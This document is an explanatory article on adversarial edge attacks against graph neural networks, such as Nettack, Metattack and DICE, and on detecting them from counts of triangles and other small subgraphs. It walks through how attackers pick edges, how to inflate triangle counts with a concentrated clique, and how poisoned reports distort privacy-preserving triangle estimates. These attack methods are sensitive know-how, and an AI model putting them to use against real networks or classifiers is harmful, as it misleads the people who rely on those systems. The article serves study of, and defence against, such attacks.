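# Detecting adversarially modified graphs from counts of small subgraphs

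## Graphs, attacks on them, and small subgraph counts

A graph is a set of nodes and a set of edges, each joining two nodes. In a citation graph, the nodes are papers and the edges are citations; in a social network, they are accounts and friendships. The degree of a node is the number of edges it has. Nodes often have features as well, such as a list of the words that occur in a paper. Graph neural networks are machine-learning models that use the edges and features to predict a class, either for each node (the topic of a paper) or for a whole graph (whether a molecule is toxic). An attacker can make such a model predict the wrong class by adding or deleting a few edges. One proposed way to detect the attack is to count small patterns in the graph, such as triangles, and look for counts that would be unlikely in an unmodified graph.

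The graphs below are undirected, with at most one edge between any two nodes and no edge from a node to itself.

### How a graph neural network classifies a node

Attack experiments often target the graph convolutional network (GCN), which works by message passing. Every node starts with its feature vector. The first layer replaces the vector of node v with a weighted sum of its own vector and those of its neighbours, where neighbour u has the weight 1/√((d(u)+1)(d(v)+1)) and d stands for degree. It then multiplies the sum by a matrix of learned weights and sets negative entries to zero. A second layer repeats the averaging on the new vectors, so that information from two edges away reaches v, and turns the result into a probability for each class. Training adjusts the matrices until the predictions fit the nodes whose classes are known. The averaging helps because neighbours tend to share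 a class (homophily). It also makes the GCN vulnerable, because an edge to a node of another class mixes misleading features into v's vector even when v's own features are unchanged. Such an edge has a larger effect on a node with few neighbours.

### The attack as an optimisation problem

Jo, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *On Measuring Unnoticeability of Graph Adversarial Attacks*, write the attack as a constrained optimisation. Leaving out changes to node features, the attacker has a graph G, a target model f and an attack budget Δ, and looks for the graph G′ that

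- minimises the accuracy of f on G′,
- subject to G′ differing from G in at most Δ edges.

They also require some measure of how noticeable the change is, U(G′ | G), to stay below a limit. Detection enters the problem through U, since one possible choice of U is a comparison of triangle counts. The attack rate is Δ divided by the number of edges in G. Many of the experiments use Cora, a citation graph with 2,708 papers and 5,069 edges, where an attack rate of 5% means 253 changed edges.

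Günnemann's robustness chapter in *Graph Neural Networks* gives a practical reason for limiting the number of changed edges rather than requiring directly that G′ look like G. A person can check that two images look alike, but not that two large graphs do, and some formal distances between graphs are intractable to compute. An edge budget is easy to check, but it is a crude proxy for similarity because it treats all edges alike wherever they lie.

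Even with a small budget, there are too many possible changes to try them all. Cora has 3,665,278 pairs of nodes, so there are about 5.5 × 10³⁰ ways to choose five pairs to change. Attackers therefore build G′ greedily, one edge at a time, or follow gradients.

An attack may target one node or the whole graph. Zügner, Akbarnejad and Günnemann (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Networks for Graph Data*, tried to change the predicted class of a single target node, either by editing the target's own edges (a direct attack) or only those of other nodes (an influencer attack). Zügner and Günnemann (2019), in *Adversarial Attacks on Graph Neural Networks via Meta Learning*, tried to lower accuracy across all the unlabelled nodes. The difference matters greatly for detection, because changing a handful of edges may be enough to make the model misclassify one paper in Cora, while published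 attacks on the whole graph often change hundreds.

Attacks also differ in their timing. An evasion attack changes the graph after training, when the model's weights are fixed. A poisoning attack changes it before training, so the model learns its weights from G′. The attacker then has to solve a two-level problem, choosing the edges that will do the most harm after a model is trained on them. Zügner and colleagues considered poisoning the realistic case for node classification, because training and prediction usually use the same graph. Poisoning is also harder to defend against, because the defender may never have seen the graph without the attacker's edges.

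### The attacks in later experiments

Random insertion adds edges between random pairs of nodes and serves as a baseline. Structack requires only the graph's edges. It picks nodes with low centrality, using a measure such as PageRank, and joins the pairs whose positions in the graph are least similar. DICE ("delete internally, connect externally") requires the class labels. It deletes edges between nodes of the same class and adds edges between nodes of different classes.

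Nettack attacks one target node. It trains a simplified GCN as a stand-in for the victim model and repeatedly makes the change that most raises the log-probability of a wrong class relative to the original class. To make detection from graph statistics harder, it rejects any edit that would shift the graph's degree distribution too far. Metattack attacks the whole graph before training. It treats the adjacency matrix as a hyperparameter, computes how the loss after training would respond to each possible edit, and adds or removes the edge that would do the most damage. It repeats this until the edit budget runs out.

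PGD (projected gradient descent) lets every pair of nodes change by a fraction between 0 and 1. It moves these fractions along the gradient of the attacker's objective while keeping their total within the budget, then converts them to whole edge changes. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Graphs* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2020) also describes a min-max version for a model that is retrained after the attack. GradArgmax computes the gradient for every pair, makes the single edit that the gradient indicates would most help the attacker, and repeats.

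### How strong the attacks are now

Ngo, Alom and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks*, re-ran seven attacks on single nodes under one protocol, in more than 453,000 experiments. They tuned the victim models properly and chose targets across the whole range of degrees, using only nodes that the model had classified correctly. When Nettack changed one edge before training, a GCN on Cora misclassified 33.5% of the targets. With five changes, the attacks reached a misclassification rate of about 70% on Cora and Citeseer, another citation graph.

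Even without a defence, misclassification rates for high-degree nodes were between 5% and 28%, and Ngo and colleagues argue that earlier evaluations overstated the attacks by including too few of these nodes. GNNGuard, a defence that gives less weight to edges between dissimilar nodes, cut the average success rate of attacks that made a single change before training to 5.9% on three citation graphs. Most of these attackers did not know about the defence, so the low figure is little evidence of how well it would resist an adaptive attack, one designed with knowledge of it.

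*Kernel-Complexity Edge Sanitization for Training-Free Defense against Structural Graph Attacks* (Jia, Ma and colleagues, 2026) gives the accuracy of an undefended GCN under attacks on the whole graph, where the attacker may change up to 25% of the edges. MINMAX is the min-max version of PGD, and "random" here includes both edge deletions and insertions. Polblogs is a graph of links between political blogs.

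| Graph | No attack | Random | DICE | MINMAX | Metattack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 83.7% | 77.6% | 76.2% | 60.7% | 53.1% |
| Citeseer | 72.5% | 70.4% | 67.7% | 66.3% | 57.6% |
| Pubmed | 85.7% | 84.1% | 81.7% | 55.7% | 46.1% |
| Polblogs | 95.7% | 81.3% | 71.5% | 70.1% | 63.1% |

On the citation graphs, random edits do little damage and the optimised attacks do most of it. The exact figures call for some caution, because Jia and colleagues were promoting their own defence and set-ups differ between papers. At the same 25% rate of Metattack on Pubmed, *RGDM* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports 75.5% for a plain GCN, nearly 30 points above Jia and colleagues' figure. These budgets are also large. On Cora, 25% is 1,267 edges, while the single-node attacks change one to five edges, or at most 0.1%.

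### Small patterns and how to count them

Five patterns recur below. A two-edge path is three nodes joined by two edges. A star is one centre joined to several leaves, so a two-edge path is a star with two leaves. A triangle is three nodes all joined to one another, a four-cycle is a closed loop through four nodes, and a clique of four is four nodes with all six possible edges between them.

The subgraph count of a pattern is the number of copies of it in the graph. The graph may have extra edges among the nodes of a copy, and if it has none, the copy is called induced. For example, a triangle contains three two-edge paths, none of them induced.

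Suppose a graph has nodes a, b, c, d and e, where a, b, c and d form a clique and e is connected only to d. The graph has seven edges, and the nodes have degrees 3, 3, 3, 4 and 1, respectively.

| Pattern | Copies | Induced copies |
|---|---|---|
| Two-edge path | 15 | 3 |
| Star with three leaves | 7 | 0 |
| Triangle | 4 | 4 |
| Four-cycle | 3 | 0 |
| Clique of four | 1 | 1 |

Degrees alone give the first two rows of the middle column. A node of degree d is the centre of d(d−1)/2 two-edge paths, so the total is 3 + 3 + 3 + 6 + 0 = 15. It is also the centre of d(d−1)(d−2)/6 stars with three leaves, so that total is 1 + 1 + 1 + 4 + 0 = 7. Every triangle lies inside the clique, and each choice of three of its four nodes gives one, so there are four. The three four-cycles are the three ways to loop through a, b, c and d, and none is induced because the clique also contains the diagonals. Each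 triangle contains three two-edge paths, so the four triangles account for twelve of the fifteen. The other three are induced: e–d–a, e–d–b and e–d–c.

Let c(u,v) be the number of common neighbours of two nodes u and v, meaning the nodes joined to both. If u and v are themselves joined, c(u,v) is the number of triangles that contain their edge. For example, the edge between a and b is in two triangles, and the edge between d and e is in none. Adding an edge between u and v therefore raises the triangle count by c(u,v), and deleting it lowers the count by the same amount.

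The clustering coefficient of a node is the share of pairs of its neighbours that are joined. For a, b and c it is 1. Node d has four neighbours, which form six pairs, and three of those pairs are joined, so its coefficient is 1/2. Node e has only one neighbour and therefore no pairs, and software usually records its coefficient as 0.

Network biologists, who compare protein networks this way, call small connected induced subgraphs graphlets. They also record each node's position in a graphlet. A two-edge path has two kinds of position, called orbits, because its two ends are interchangeable. In the example, d is in the middle three times, e is at an end three times, and a, b and c are each at an end once. Graphlets of two to five nodes have 73 orbits in total, so one can describe each node by 73 counts instead of its degree alone.

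### What a defender holds, and what to flag

How much a defender can learn from subgraph counts depends heavily on what is available to compare with the suspect graph. A defender who kept the original graph can subtract one set of counts from the other. More often, there may be earlier snapshots of the same network or a collection of similar graphs known to be clean, which show only what range of counts is normal. In the worst case, the defender has just the suspect graph.

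Detection can also mean different tasks. Flagging a graph means deciding whether anybody has tampered with it. This suits a whole-graph test, which compares one number or one distribution with a clean reference. Flagging a node means identifying which prediction the attacker targeted. Flagging an edge means identifying which connection the attacker added, usually by scoring each edge and inspecting those with the highest scores. Deleted edges are harder to handle because they are no longer there to score, so a defender has to look for them among the millions of unjoined pairs of nodes. A method may do well at one task and fail at another. For example, a test may correctly detect tampering somewhere in Cora without identifying which of 5,000 edges to remove.

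### How to measure detection

Most studies of edge scores report the AUROC, the probability that a detector ranks a random tampered item as more suspicious than a random clean one. For example, if two inserted edges score 0.9 and 0.4 and three clean edges score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the inserted edge scores higher in five of the six possible inserted-clean pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

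AUROC does not depend on how rare the tampered items are. To account for rarity, one needs the false-alarm rate, which is the share of clean items that the detector flags at a chosen threshold. At a rate of 5%, the detector flags 253 clean edges on Cora. If the attacker inserted 253 edges and the detector finds them all, half of the flagged edges are false alarms. If the attacker inserted only five and the detector finds them all, 253 of the 258 flagged edges are false alarms.

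The usual tool for comparing whole graphs is the two-sample Kolmogorov-Smirnov test. It takes a quantity that every node has, such as its degree or clustering coefficient, and computes the share of nodes at or below each value x in the reference graph and in the suspect graph. The statistic D is the largest gap between the two shares. If 40% of the nodes in one graph and 45% in the other have degree 2 or less, and no other value gives a wider gap, then D is 0.05. The test rejects the hypothesis that both samples come from the same distribution when D is too large to attribute to chance. With n nodes in each graph, the threshold at the 5% significance level is roughly 1.36 × √(2/n), or 0.037 for a graph of Cora's size. This threshold assumes independent samples, but a graph and its tampered copy share nearly all their edges, so the significance level is only nominal when the defender compares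 the two.

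## How adding or deleting an edge changes each count

Adding or deleting an edge changes the count of any pattern only by creating or destroying copies that contain that edge. When an attacker joins two nodes u and v, the count rises by the number of copies that were missing only the edge between them. For triangles, this number is c(u,v).

### The change for each pattern

In the formulas below, d(u) and d(v) are the degrees of u and v before the edge is added. C(n,k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n, so C(4,2) is 6. S(u) is the number of two-edge paths that start at u, or the sum of d(x) − 1 over the neighbours x of u. The last column is for adding an edge between a and e in the earlier five-node example, where a, b, c and d form a clique and e is connected only to d.

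| Pattern | Increase when u and v become joined | Joining a and e |
|---|---|---|
| Two-edge path | d(u) + d(v) | 4 |
| Star with k leaves | C(d(u), k−1) + C(d(v), k−1) | 3 (for k = 3) |
| Triangle | c(u,v) | 1 |
| Four-cycle | number of three-edge paths from u to v | 2 |
| Clique of four | number of edges among the common neighbours | 0 |
| Three-edge path | d(u)d(v) + S(u) + S(v) − 3c(u,v) | 10 |
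| Induced two-edge path | d(u) + d(v) − 3c(u,v) | 1 |

Adding the edge uv creates d(u) two-edge paths centred at u, since one end is v and the other can be any of u's existing neighbours. Similarly, it creates d(v) paths centred at v. It also creates C(d(u), k−1) stars with k leaves centred at u, because v is one leaf and the other k − 1 come from u's existing neighbours. *Guided Graph Generation* (2023) points out that a graph's degree distribution fixes all its star counts.

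Adding an edge uv turns each three-edge path from u to v into a four-cycle. In the example, adding the edge between a and e closes two such paths, e–d–b–a and e–d–c–a. The new edge creates a four-clique only if u and v have two common neighbours that are joined to each other. Nodes a and e have only one common neighbour, d, so no four-clique appears.

Three-edge paths are harder to count because the new edge can be in the middle or at an end. If it is in the middle, the path also includes a neighbour of u and a neighbour of v. There are d(u)d(v) ways to choose these neighbours, but c(u,v) of them use the same node twice and form a triangle instead of a path. If the new edge is at an end, the path can go from v to u and then along two more edges. S(u) counts these continuations, including c(u,v) that return to v and so aren't paths. The same applies to paths that go from u to v and then along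 two more edges, so c(u,v) is subtracted three times in total.

These subtractions are easy to miss. *Fully Dynamic Four-Vertex Subgraph Counting* (Hanauer, Henzinger and Hua, 2021) gave algorithms that update the counts of all connected four-node patterns as edges are added or deleted, but its formula for one case of the end position left out the common neighbours. *Fully Dynamic Triangle and 4-Vertex Subgraph Counting* (Hanauer, Heck and colleagues, 2026) corrected the formula and tested improved versions of the algorithms on 56 large graphs. They were on average up to four orders of magnitude faster than recounting from scratch, so it is practical for a defender monitoring a changing network to update these counts after each edit.

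Adding the edge uv both creates and destroys induced two-edge paths. Each neighbour x of u that is not a neighbour of v forms a new induced path x–u–v, which gives d(u) − c(u,v) new paths through u. Similarly, there are d(v) − c(u,v) new paths through v. But for each common neighbour w, the path u–w–v is no longer induced, because its ends are now joined. The total change is d(u) + d(v) − 3c(u,v), which can be negative. For example, if u and v each have ten neighbours and share all of them, the new edge creates ten triangles and removes ten induced two-edge paths. A detector based on the assumption that adding edges raises every count would be wrong in this case.

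Adding an edge between u and v also changes clustering coefficients. If u was in t(u) triangles before the addition, its coefficient afterwards is (t(u) + c(u,v)) / C(d(u)+1, 2). When u and v have no common neighbour, this is the old value multiplied by (d(u)−1)/(d(u)+1). If u had two neighbours that were joined to each other, its coefficient falls from 1 to 1/3, but if u had degree 50, its coefficient falls by only 4%. The coefficient of any common neighbour of u and v rises, because one more pair of its neighbours is now joined.

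Deleting the edge between u and v reverses the change given by each formula, with the degrees measured after the deletion. In terms of the degrees before the deletion, the number of two-edge paths falls by d(u) + d(v) − 2.

With several edits, the formulas are exact only if one applies them in sequence and updates the degrees and common neighbours after each edit. The order of the edits does not affect the total change. For example, if three nodes have no edges or common neighbours between them, c(u,v) is zero for all three pairs in the original graph, yet joining all three creates a triangle. *Guided Graph Generation* uses such sequential updates to build synthetic graphs whose counts match chosen targets, and an attacker could use them to keep selected counts fixed.

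### What 264 random edits do to Cora

The full Cora graph has 2,708 nodes, 5,278 edges and 1,630 triangles, according to *TopoTune* (2024) and *TopoBench* (2024). Attack experiments often use only its largest connected component, which has 2,485 nodes, 5,069 edges and, according to *On the Power of Edge Independent Graph Models* (2021), 1,558 triangles. A 5% attack rate on the full graph means changing 264 edges.

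The number of two-edge paths has to be calculated indirectly, from the share that are closed, meaning that their ends are joined. Network Repository, an online collection of graph data, lists this share as 9.97% for its copy of Cora. Each triangle contains three closed paths, so 1,630 triangles imply 3 × 1,630 / 0.0997, or about 49,000 two-edge paths. That copy has slightly more edges, about 5,400, and apparently about 1,800 triangles, which would imply 54,000 paths. A figure of 50,000 is accurate enough for the estimates below.

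Suppose an attacker adds 264 edges to Cora between random pairs of unjoined nodes. About 45,000 of Cora's 50,000 two-edge paths have unjoined ends, and joining the ends of any of them would create a triangle. Cora has 3,660,000 unjoined pairs, so the average pair has 45,000 / 3,660,000 ≈ 0.012 common neighbours, and the 264 additions create about three triangles. The average degree is 3.9, so the same additions create about 2,060 two-edge paths, or 7.8 each.

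Suppose the attacker instead deletes 264 of the 5,278 edges at random. An existing edge is in 3 × 1,630 / 5,278 ≈ 0.93 triangles on average. Multiplying by 264 gives 245, but this counts a triangle twice if it loses two edges. A triangle survives only if all three of its edges do, which has probability of about 0.95³, so the expected loss is 1,630 × (1 − 0.95³) ≈ 232.

| Count | Original | 264 random additions | 264 random deletions |
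|---|---|---|---|
| Two-edge paths | about 50,000 | +2,060 (4%) | −4,900 (10%) |
| Triangles | 1,630 | +3 (0.2%) | −232 (14%) |

Deletion destroys an even larger share of the copies of larger patterns. At an attack rate r, a pattern with e edges loses 1 − (1−r)^e of its copies. *TopoBench* lists 220 four-node cliques in Cora. Each has six edges, so deleting 5% of the graph's edges at random destroys about 58 of the cliques, or 26%.

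The asymmetry arises because existing edges are clustered. Papers that cite one another tend to share other citations, so the ends of an existing edge have about 75 times as many common neighbours as a random unjoined pair. If Cora's edges were placed at random, it would have only about ten triangles. Random deletion therefore removes edges from clustered parts of the graph, while random addition almost always joins unrelated parts. The asymmetry is smaller for two-edge paths. It arises there because existing edges are more likely to touch high-degree nodes, so deleting a random edge removes about 19 two-edge paths on average, while adding one creates 7.8.

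### Attacks that join dissimilar nodes

In a graph with homophily, joining nodes of different classes is an effective way to mislead a GCN. Such nodes usually have few neighbours in common, so an attack made up mostly of these additions should increase the number of two-edge paths but barely change the number of triangles, which is closer to the middle column of the table than to the right-hand one.

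A test based on triangles alone could therefore miss the attack completely. The share of two-edge paths that are closed is more sensitive, because adding edges increases the total number of these paths but leaves the number of closed ones almost constant. After 264 random additions to Cora, the share falls from 9.8% to about 9.4%. Random deletions reduce it by a similar amount, to about 9.3%, so you could not tell from the ratio alone whether edges had been added or deleted. You could tell from the two raw counts, which rise under addition and fall under deletion. Whether a shift of half a percentage point is noticeable depends on how much the ratio varies between clean graphs.

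DICE would change the triangle total more, because it also deletes edges within classes. *Node classification in networks via simplicial interactions* (2023) breaks down Cora's edges and triangles by class, using a version with 5,429 edges. Of these edges, 1,154 join different classes, and 267 of the 1,630 triangles include more than one class. A mixed triangle has two or three cross-class edges, so the average cross-class edge belongs to 0.46 to 0.69 triangles, while the average edge within a class belongs to about one. If DICE used half of its 264 edits for deletions, it would destroy roughly 130 triangles and create one or two.

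The same breakdown gives some support for examining edges one at a time. On average, an ordinary citation between classes is in about 40 to 55 times as many triangles as a randomly added edge, so an added edge tends to stand out even among cross-class edges. However, many clean edges are also in no triangles, including the only edge of any paper with a single link.

Random edits are only a baseline for optimised attacks, because Metattack and PGD choose pairs of nodes by their effect on the model's loss, and those pairs may have unusual degrees. If an attacker joined 132 pairs of nodes that each had one neighbour, the number of two-edge paths would rise by only 264. That is half as many as joining pairs of degree-two nodes would add, and about a quarter of what random additions would. An attack on a single node hardly changes the totals. Five random additions to Cora create an average of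 0.06 triangles and 39 two-edge paths, the latter equal to 0.08% of the existing paths.

### A bound that holds for every pattern

A general result limits how far any attacker can move any count. It uses the density of a pattern F in a graph with n nodes. Assign each node of F to a node of the graph, independently and at random. The density is the probability that every edge of F lands on an edge of the graph. If an attacker edits Δ pairs, the density changes by at most

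e(F) · 2Δ / n²,

where e(F) is the number of edges in F.

The proof uses the same random assignment for the original and the edited graph. The outcomes can differ only if some edge of F lands on an edited pair. Each edge of F is equally likely to land on any of the n² ordered pairs. The Δ edits account for 2Δ of these pairs, since each edit counts in both directions, so each edge of F lands on an edited pair with probability 2Δ/n². Summing over all e(F) edges gives the bound.

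For Cora with 264 edits, the bound is too loose to rule out any change in triangles or two-edge paths that a defender would care about. It limits the change in triangle density to 3 × 528 / 2,708² ≈ 0.0002, but the density itself is only 0.0000005. In counts, the bound allows a change of Δ × n, or about 715,000 triangles, which is 439 times as many as Cora contains. For two-edge paths, it allows a change of about 1.4 million, compared with 50,000 in the graph.

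The bound is loose because it allows for an edited pair that has every other node as a common neighbour. This cannot happen in Cora, where the highest degree is about 169. Data privacy researchers use a tighter measure, the local sensitivity of a count, which is the most that one edit can change the count in the given graph. For triangles, *Private Graph Data Release* (2021) gives this as the largest number of common neighbours of any two nodes. Two nodes cannot share more neighbours than either one has, so one edit to Cora changes the triangle count by at most 169. Each addition can raise the highest degree by one, so 264 edits change the count by at most 169 + 170 + … + 432, or about 79,000. This is a ninth of the density bound but still 49 times the number of triangles in the unedited graph.

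The bound becomes informative in a dense graph. A graph with 1,000 nodes and half of all pairs joined at random has about 250,000 edges and 20.8 million triangles. In that graph, 264 edits can change the triangle count by at most 264,000, or 1.3%, wherever the attacker places them. If the triangle counts of clean graphs of this kind differ by more than that, no test of the triangle count can reliably detect the attack.

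In a random graph where a share p of the pairs is joined, an attack rate r changes the density of a subgraph F with e(F) edges by at most a fraction e(F) · r / p^(e(F)−1) of its original value. For triangles this is 3r/p², so the bound is useful only when r is much smaller than p²/3. That limits the attack rate to well below 8% at p = 0.5, and to less than one edge at Cora's p of 0.0014.

### The largest change a budget can buy

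An attacker who wants to change a count, rather than mislead a classifier, can change it far more than random edits do. *Differentially Private Range Subgraph Counting* (Chen, Bai and Peng, 2026) describes subgraph counts as highly sensitive because a single edge can belong to many copies of a subgraph. An attacker can take full advantage of this by concentrating the edits.

An attacker who adds 264 edges to Cora can more than double its triangle count, whereas adding the same number at random creates about three triangles. The attacker can use 253 of the edges to build a clique on 23 nodes, which contains 1,771 triangles. Joining one more node to 11 members of the clique uses the remaining edges and adds 55 triangles, for a total of 1,826. If all 24 nodes are neighbours of Cora's highest-degree node, every added edge also closes a triangle with that node, which brings the total to 2,090.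 This is possible because the highest-degree node has about 169 neighbours, and few of them are joined to one another.

The number of two-edge paths rises most under a different arrangement, in which the attacker attaches all 264 edges to the highest-degree node. This adds about 80,000 paths, compared with 2,060 for random additions. The node would then have 433 neighbours, so its degree alone would reveal the attack.

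Choosing the k edge additions that maximise the number of copies of a given pattern is hard in general. Xiao, Li and Mouratidis (2026) call this problem kSub and prove, in *Graph perturbation analysis for subgraph counting*, that it is NP-hard even to approximate within a constant factor. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a result within some fixed factor of the best possible for every graph and pattern.

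Choosing which edges to add is difficult because additions interact. An edge that completes no copies of a subgraph by itself may complete many after the attacker has added two others. Xiao and colleagues therefore relax the problem to a top-k selection, narrow the search, and estimate the answer by sampling on large graphs. Their method found edge additions that expose weaknesses in graph neural networks trained to count subgraphs, and did so better than other ways of choosing the edits.

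The hardness result gives a defender little protection. It rules out a guarantee of coming close to the largest possible shift on every graph and pattern, but the clique construction above shows that a large shift can be easy to produce without that guarantee. The result also concerns an attacker who wants to change the counts as much as possible, which is an unusual aim. An attacker who wants a paper misclassified gains nothing from thousands of new triangles and would rather avoid any that attract attention.

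### Poisoned triangle counts

In some settings, the count itself is the target. In local differential privacy, users do not trust the organisation that collects their data, so each user randomises their own list of neighbours before sending it. The usual method is randomised response, which reports each entry truthfully with probability e^ε/(1+e^ε) and otherwise flips it. A smaller ε means more privacy and more noise. The collector assembles a noisy graph from the reports, counts its triangles and corrects the total for the added noise.

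*Data Poisoning Attacks to Locally Differentially Private Triangle Counting Protocols* (Han, Tong and colleagues, 2026) studies an attacker who controls some users and can change a limited number of entries in each one's report, leaving the real graph unchanged. The attack greedily picks the changes that most raise the final estimate, which favours entries that close many two-edge paths at once.

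The correction for noise makes each change count for more. In one of the protocols that Han and colleagues attacked, the collector replaces each reported entry X, which is 0 or 1, with

Y = (X(e^ε + 1) − 1) / (e^ε − 1).

It then estimates the number of triangles by multiplying the three values of Y for every set of three nodes and adding up the products. The estimate is correct on average if everyone is honest. But at ε = 1, changing an entry from 0 to 1 raises its Y by 2.16 instead of 1, and every entry reported as 1 has a Y of 1.58. A forged edge therefore adds 2.16 × 1.58², or about 5.4 triangles, to the estimate for each common neighbour that appears in the reports, whereas an ordinary added edge would add one. Other combinations of reports contribute smaller amounts, some negative.

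On four real-world graphs, Han and colleagues found that these attacks could substantially distort the estimates, including when the attacker had only partial knowledge of the graph. They also tried two defences for the collector, pruning reports by degree and looking for frequently repeated patterns, but neither was sufficient. These results are good evidence that a few chosen edits can change a triangle count by a large amount, but weaker evidence about attacks on classifiers, because the attacker here aims for the largest possible shift and the noise correction magnifies it.

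*Poisoning Attacks to Local Differential Privacy Protocols for Dynamic Graphs* (Liu, Bao and colleagues, 2026) extends the problem to networks that change over time. The attacker adds fake users and connects them to chosen targets, trying to distort statistics such as the targets' triangle counts and clustering coefficients over a series of snapshots. Liu and colleagues note that putting most of the fake users into one snapshot has a strong short-term effect but raises the risk of detection, while spreading them too thinly weakens the attack.

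## The case that attacks leave a mark in subgraph counts

Adding five edges barely changes the total subgraph counts of a citation graph like Cora, but it can greatly change the counts around one node. Suppose a paper has four neighbours and belongs to three triangles, so its clustering coefficient is 1/2. An attacker then links it to five papers on another topic that have no links to its neighbours or to one another. Its clustering coefficient falls to 1/12, and the number of induced two-edge paths with the paper in the middle rises from 3 to 33.

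Random edges do little harm, so an attacker has to be selective. A new edge misleads a GCN most at a node with few neighbours. The subgraph counts around such a node are also small, so the new edge changes them by a large fraction. If this is right, attacks are easiest to detect from counts at the nodes where they do the most damage.

### Triangles in spam and fraud detection

The idea that manipulation leaves a mark in subgraph counts is older than attacks on graph neural networks. *Efficient semi-streaming algorithms for local triangle counting in massive graphs* (Becchetti et al., 2008) estimated the number of triangles at every node of very large graphs. In one application, these counts helped to separate web spam from ordinary pages. Spammers often build link farms, groups of pages that exist mainly to link to one another or to a page the spammer wants to promote, so the links around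 a spam page form differently from links that independent authors create.

*OddBall* (Akoglu, McGlohon and Faloutsos, 2010) turned a similar idea into a general detector. It uses each node's egonet, which consists of the node, its neighbours and all the edges among them. If a node has N neighbours and belongs to t triangles, its egonet has E = N + t edges, because every edge between two neighbours completes a triangle with the node. E ranges from N, when no neighbours are joined, to N(N+1)/2, when all of them are. In real graphs E roughly follows a power law, E ≈ C · N^α. OddBall fits C and α to the graph and flags nodes far from the fitted curve. Since N is the node's degree, the flagged nodes are those with too many or too few triangles for their degree.

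Suppose, for illustration, that C = 1 and α = 1.3. Before the attack, the egonet of the target in the opening example has 7 edges, and the curve predicts 6.1. After the attack it has 12 edges, and the curve predicts 17.4, so the target has moved from slightly above the curve to well below it. The method needs no labelled examples of fraud and no clean copy of the graph. Akoglu and colleagues ran it on graphs with up to 1.6 million nodes.

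Success against fraud may not carry over to attacks on classifiers. A link farm needs many links to work, whereas one to five edges may be enough to make a GCN misclassify a paper. Many unmodified papers with nine neighbours may also have only 12 edges in their egonets, in which case the target has changed a great deal without becoming unusual. Researchers later also found ways to poison OddBall.

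### Which edges the attacks pick

In *DeepInsight*, Zhu, Shan and colleagues (2021) made the most detailed version of this argument for attacks on graph neural networks. They derived which edges Nettack, Metattack and GradArgmax should tend to change, and trained a detector on the structure around attacked nodes.

Nettack's stand-in model is a two-layer GCN without the step that sets negative entries to zero, so its two rounds of averaging collapse into one weighted sum. Let s(j) measure how much more strongly node j's features support the wrong class than the original one. The attacker then tries to maximise this sum for the target v:

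Σ_j [ s(j) / √(d_v d_j) ] · Σ_k 1/d_k

Here d is the degree plus one, as in the GCN's own weights. The inner sum runs over the common neighbours of v and j, and also over v and j themselves if they share an edge. (For j = v, it runs over v and all its neighbours.)

Zhu and colleagues concluded from the formula that Nettack should tend to join the target to low-degree nodes, because degrees appear only in denominators. They also concluded that it should tend to increase the number of neighbours the target shares with other nodes, because each common neighbour adds a term to the inner sum.

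A small calculation illustrates the first conclusion and shows where it is incomplete. Suppose the target has three neighbours and the attacker adds a fourth. The new neighbour's features enter the sum with a weight of 0.138 if it had one neighbour before the attack, but only 0.023 if it had twenty. The new edge also brings those earlier neighbours within two steps of the target. If each of them has degree 4, the single one adds a weight of 0.067 and the twenty together add 0.182, so the total is about 0.205 in both cases. If all these nodes support the same wrong class, the attacker gains nothing by choosing the low-degree node.

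In the experiments, the average degree of the target's neighbours fell under Nettack. This is better evidence of a preference for low degrees than the formula, which doesn't establish one on its own.

The second conclusion needs a similar qualification, because having more common neighbours does not always mean having more triangles. Joining the target to a node x makes x a common neighbour of the target and each of x's other neighbours. This creates two-edge paths through x, and a path becomes part of a triangle only if the target is also joined to the neighbour at its other end, either by the attacker or by an existing edge.

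Nettack may well join the target to several papers from the same tightly linked group, since they would all support the same wrong class. For example, a target with two neighbours that share no edge has a clustering coefficient of 0. Joining it to three papers that all share edges with one another raises the coefficient to 3/10. Zhu and colleagues found that clustering coefficients rose under Nettack. In the opening example, where the attacker chose five unrelated papers, the coefficient fell. A detector that flags only falls or only rises would miss one of these attacks.

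For Metattack, Zhu and colleagues argued that the gradient for each possible edit is proportional to the derivative of the same weighted sum, so the attack should favor the same edges. Their derivation treats the response of the trained weights to an edit as constant. Poisoning differs from an attack on a fixed model because the weights respond to edits, so the derivation is weaker here than for Nettack. For GradArgmax, they found a gradient proportional to 1/√(d_i d_j), which again favors edges between low-degree nodes.

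### Detecting attacked nodes from 17 attributes

To test these predictions, Zhu and colleagues described each node by 17 numbers. Six concern the node itself:

- its degree and clustering coefficient
- the average degree of its neighbours
- its betweenness centrality, which adds up, over all pairs of other nodes, the share of shortest paths between them that pass through it
- its closeness centrality, which is high if the node is a short distance from all others
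- its eigenvector centrality, which is high if its neighbours are themselves central

The other eleven describe the subgraph within two steps of the node: its number of nodes, number of edges, average degree, density, the largest eigenvalue of its adjacency matrix, the share of its nodes that have only one neighbour, and the averages of the five node attributes other than degree.

A random forest then classified nodes as attacked or clean. It combines the predictions of many decision trees, each of which splits the nodes into groups using a series of thresholds on the attributes. The forest also ranks the attributes by Gini importance. If a share p of the nodes in a group is attacked, two nodes drawn at random from the group have different labels with probability 2p(1−p), which is called the Gini impurity. A good split lowers this impurity, and an attribute's Gini importance is the average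 reduction from splits that use it.

The data were three citation graphs and Polblogs. The table gives the accuracy of forests that used only the four most important attributes, with the top-ranked attribute in brackets. Zhu and colleagues lacked the computing power to run Metattack on Pubmed.

| Attack | Citeseer | Cora | Polblogs | Pubmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nettack | 0.811 (betweenness) | 0.818 (betweenness) | 0.911 (clustering coefficient) | 0.822 (betweenness) |
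| Metattack | 0.912 (betweenness) | 0.970 (betweenness) | 0.961 (betweenness) | – |
| GradArgmax | 0.958 (share of leaves) | 0.978 (share of leaves) | 0.982 (share of leaves) | 0.978 (share of leaves) |

Adding the remaining 13 attributes, for 17 in total, never raised accuracy by more than 0.016. Even a single attribute gave an accuracy above 0.75 for Nettack, around 0.9 for Metattack and up to 0.98 for GradArgmax. On Polblogs, the AUROC was 0.91 for Nettack and 0.96 for Metattack, whereas Zhu and colleagues reported about 0.86 and 0.70 for an earlier detector by Zhang, Khan and Coates (2019).

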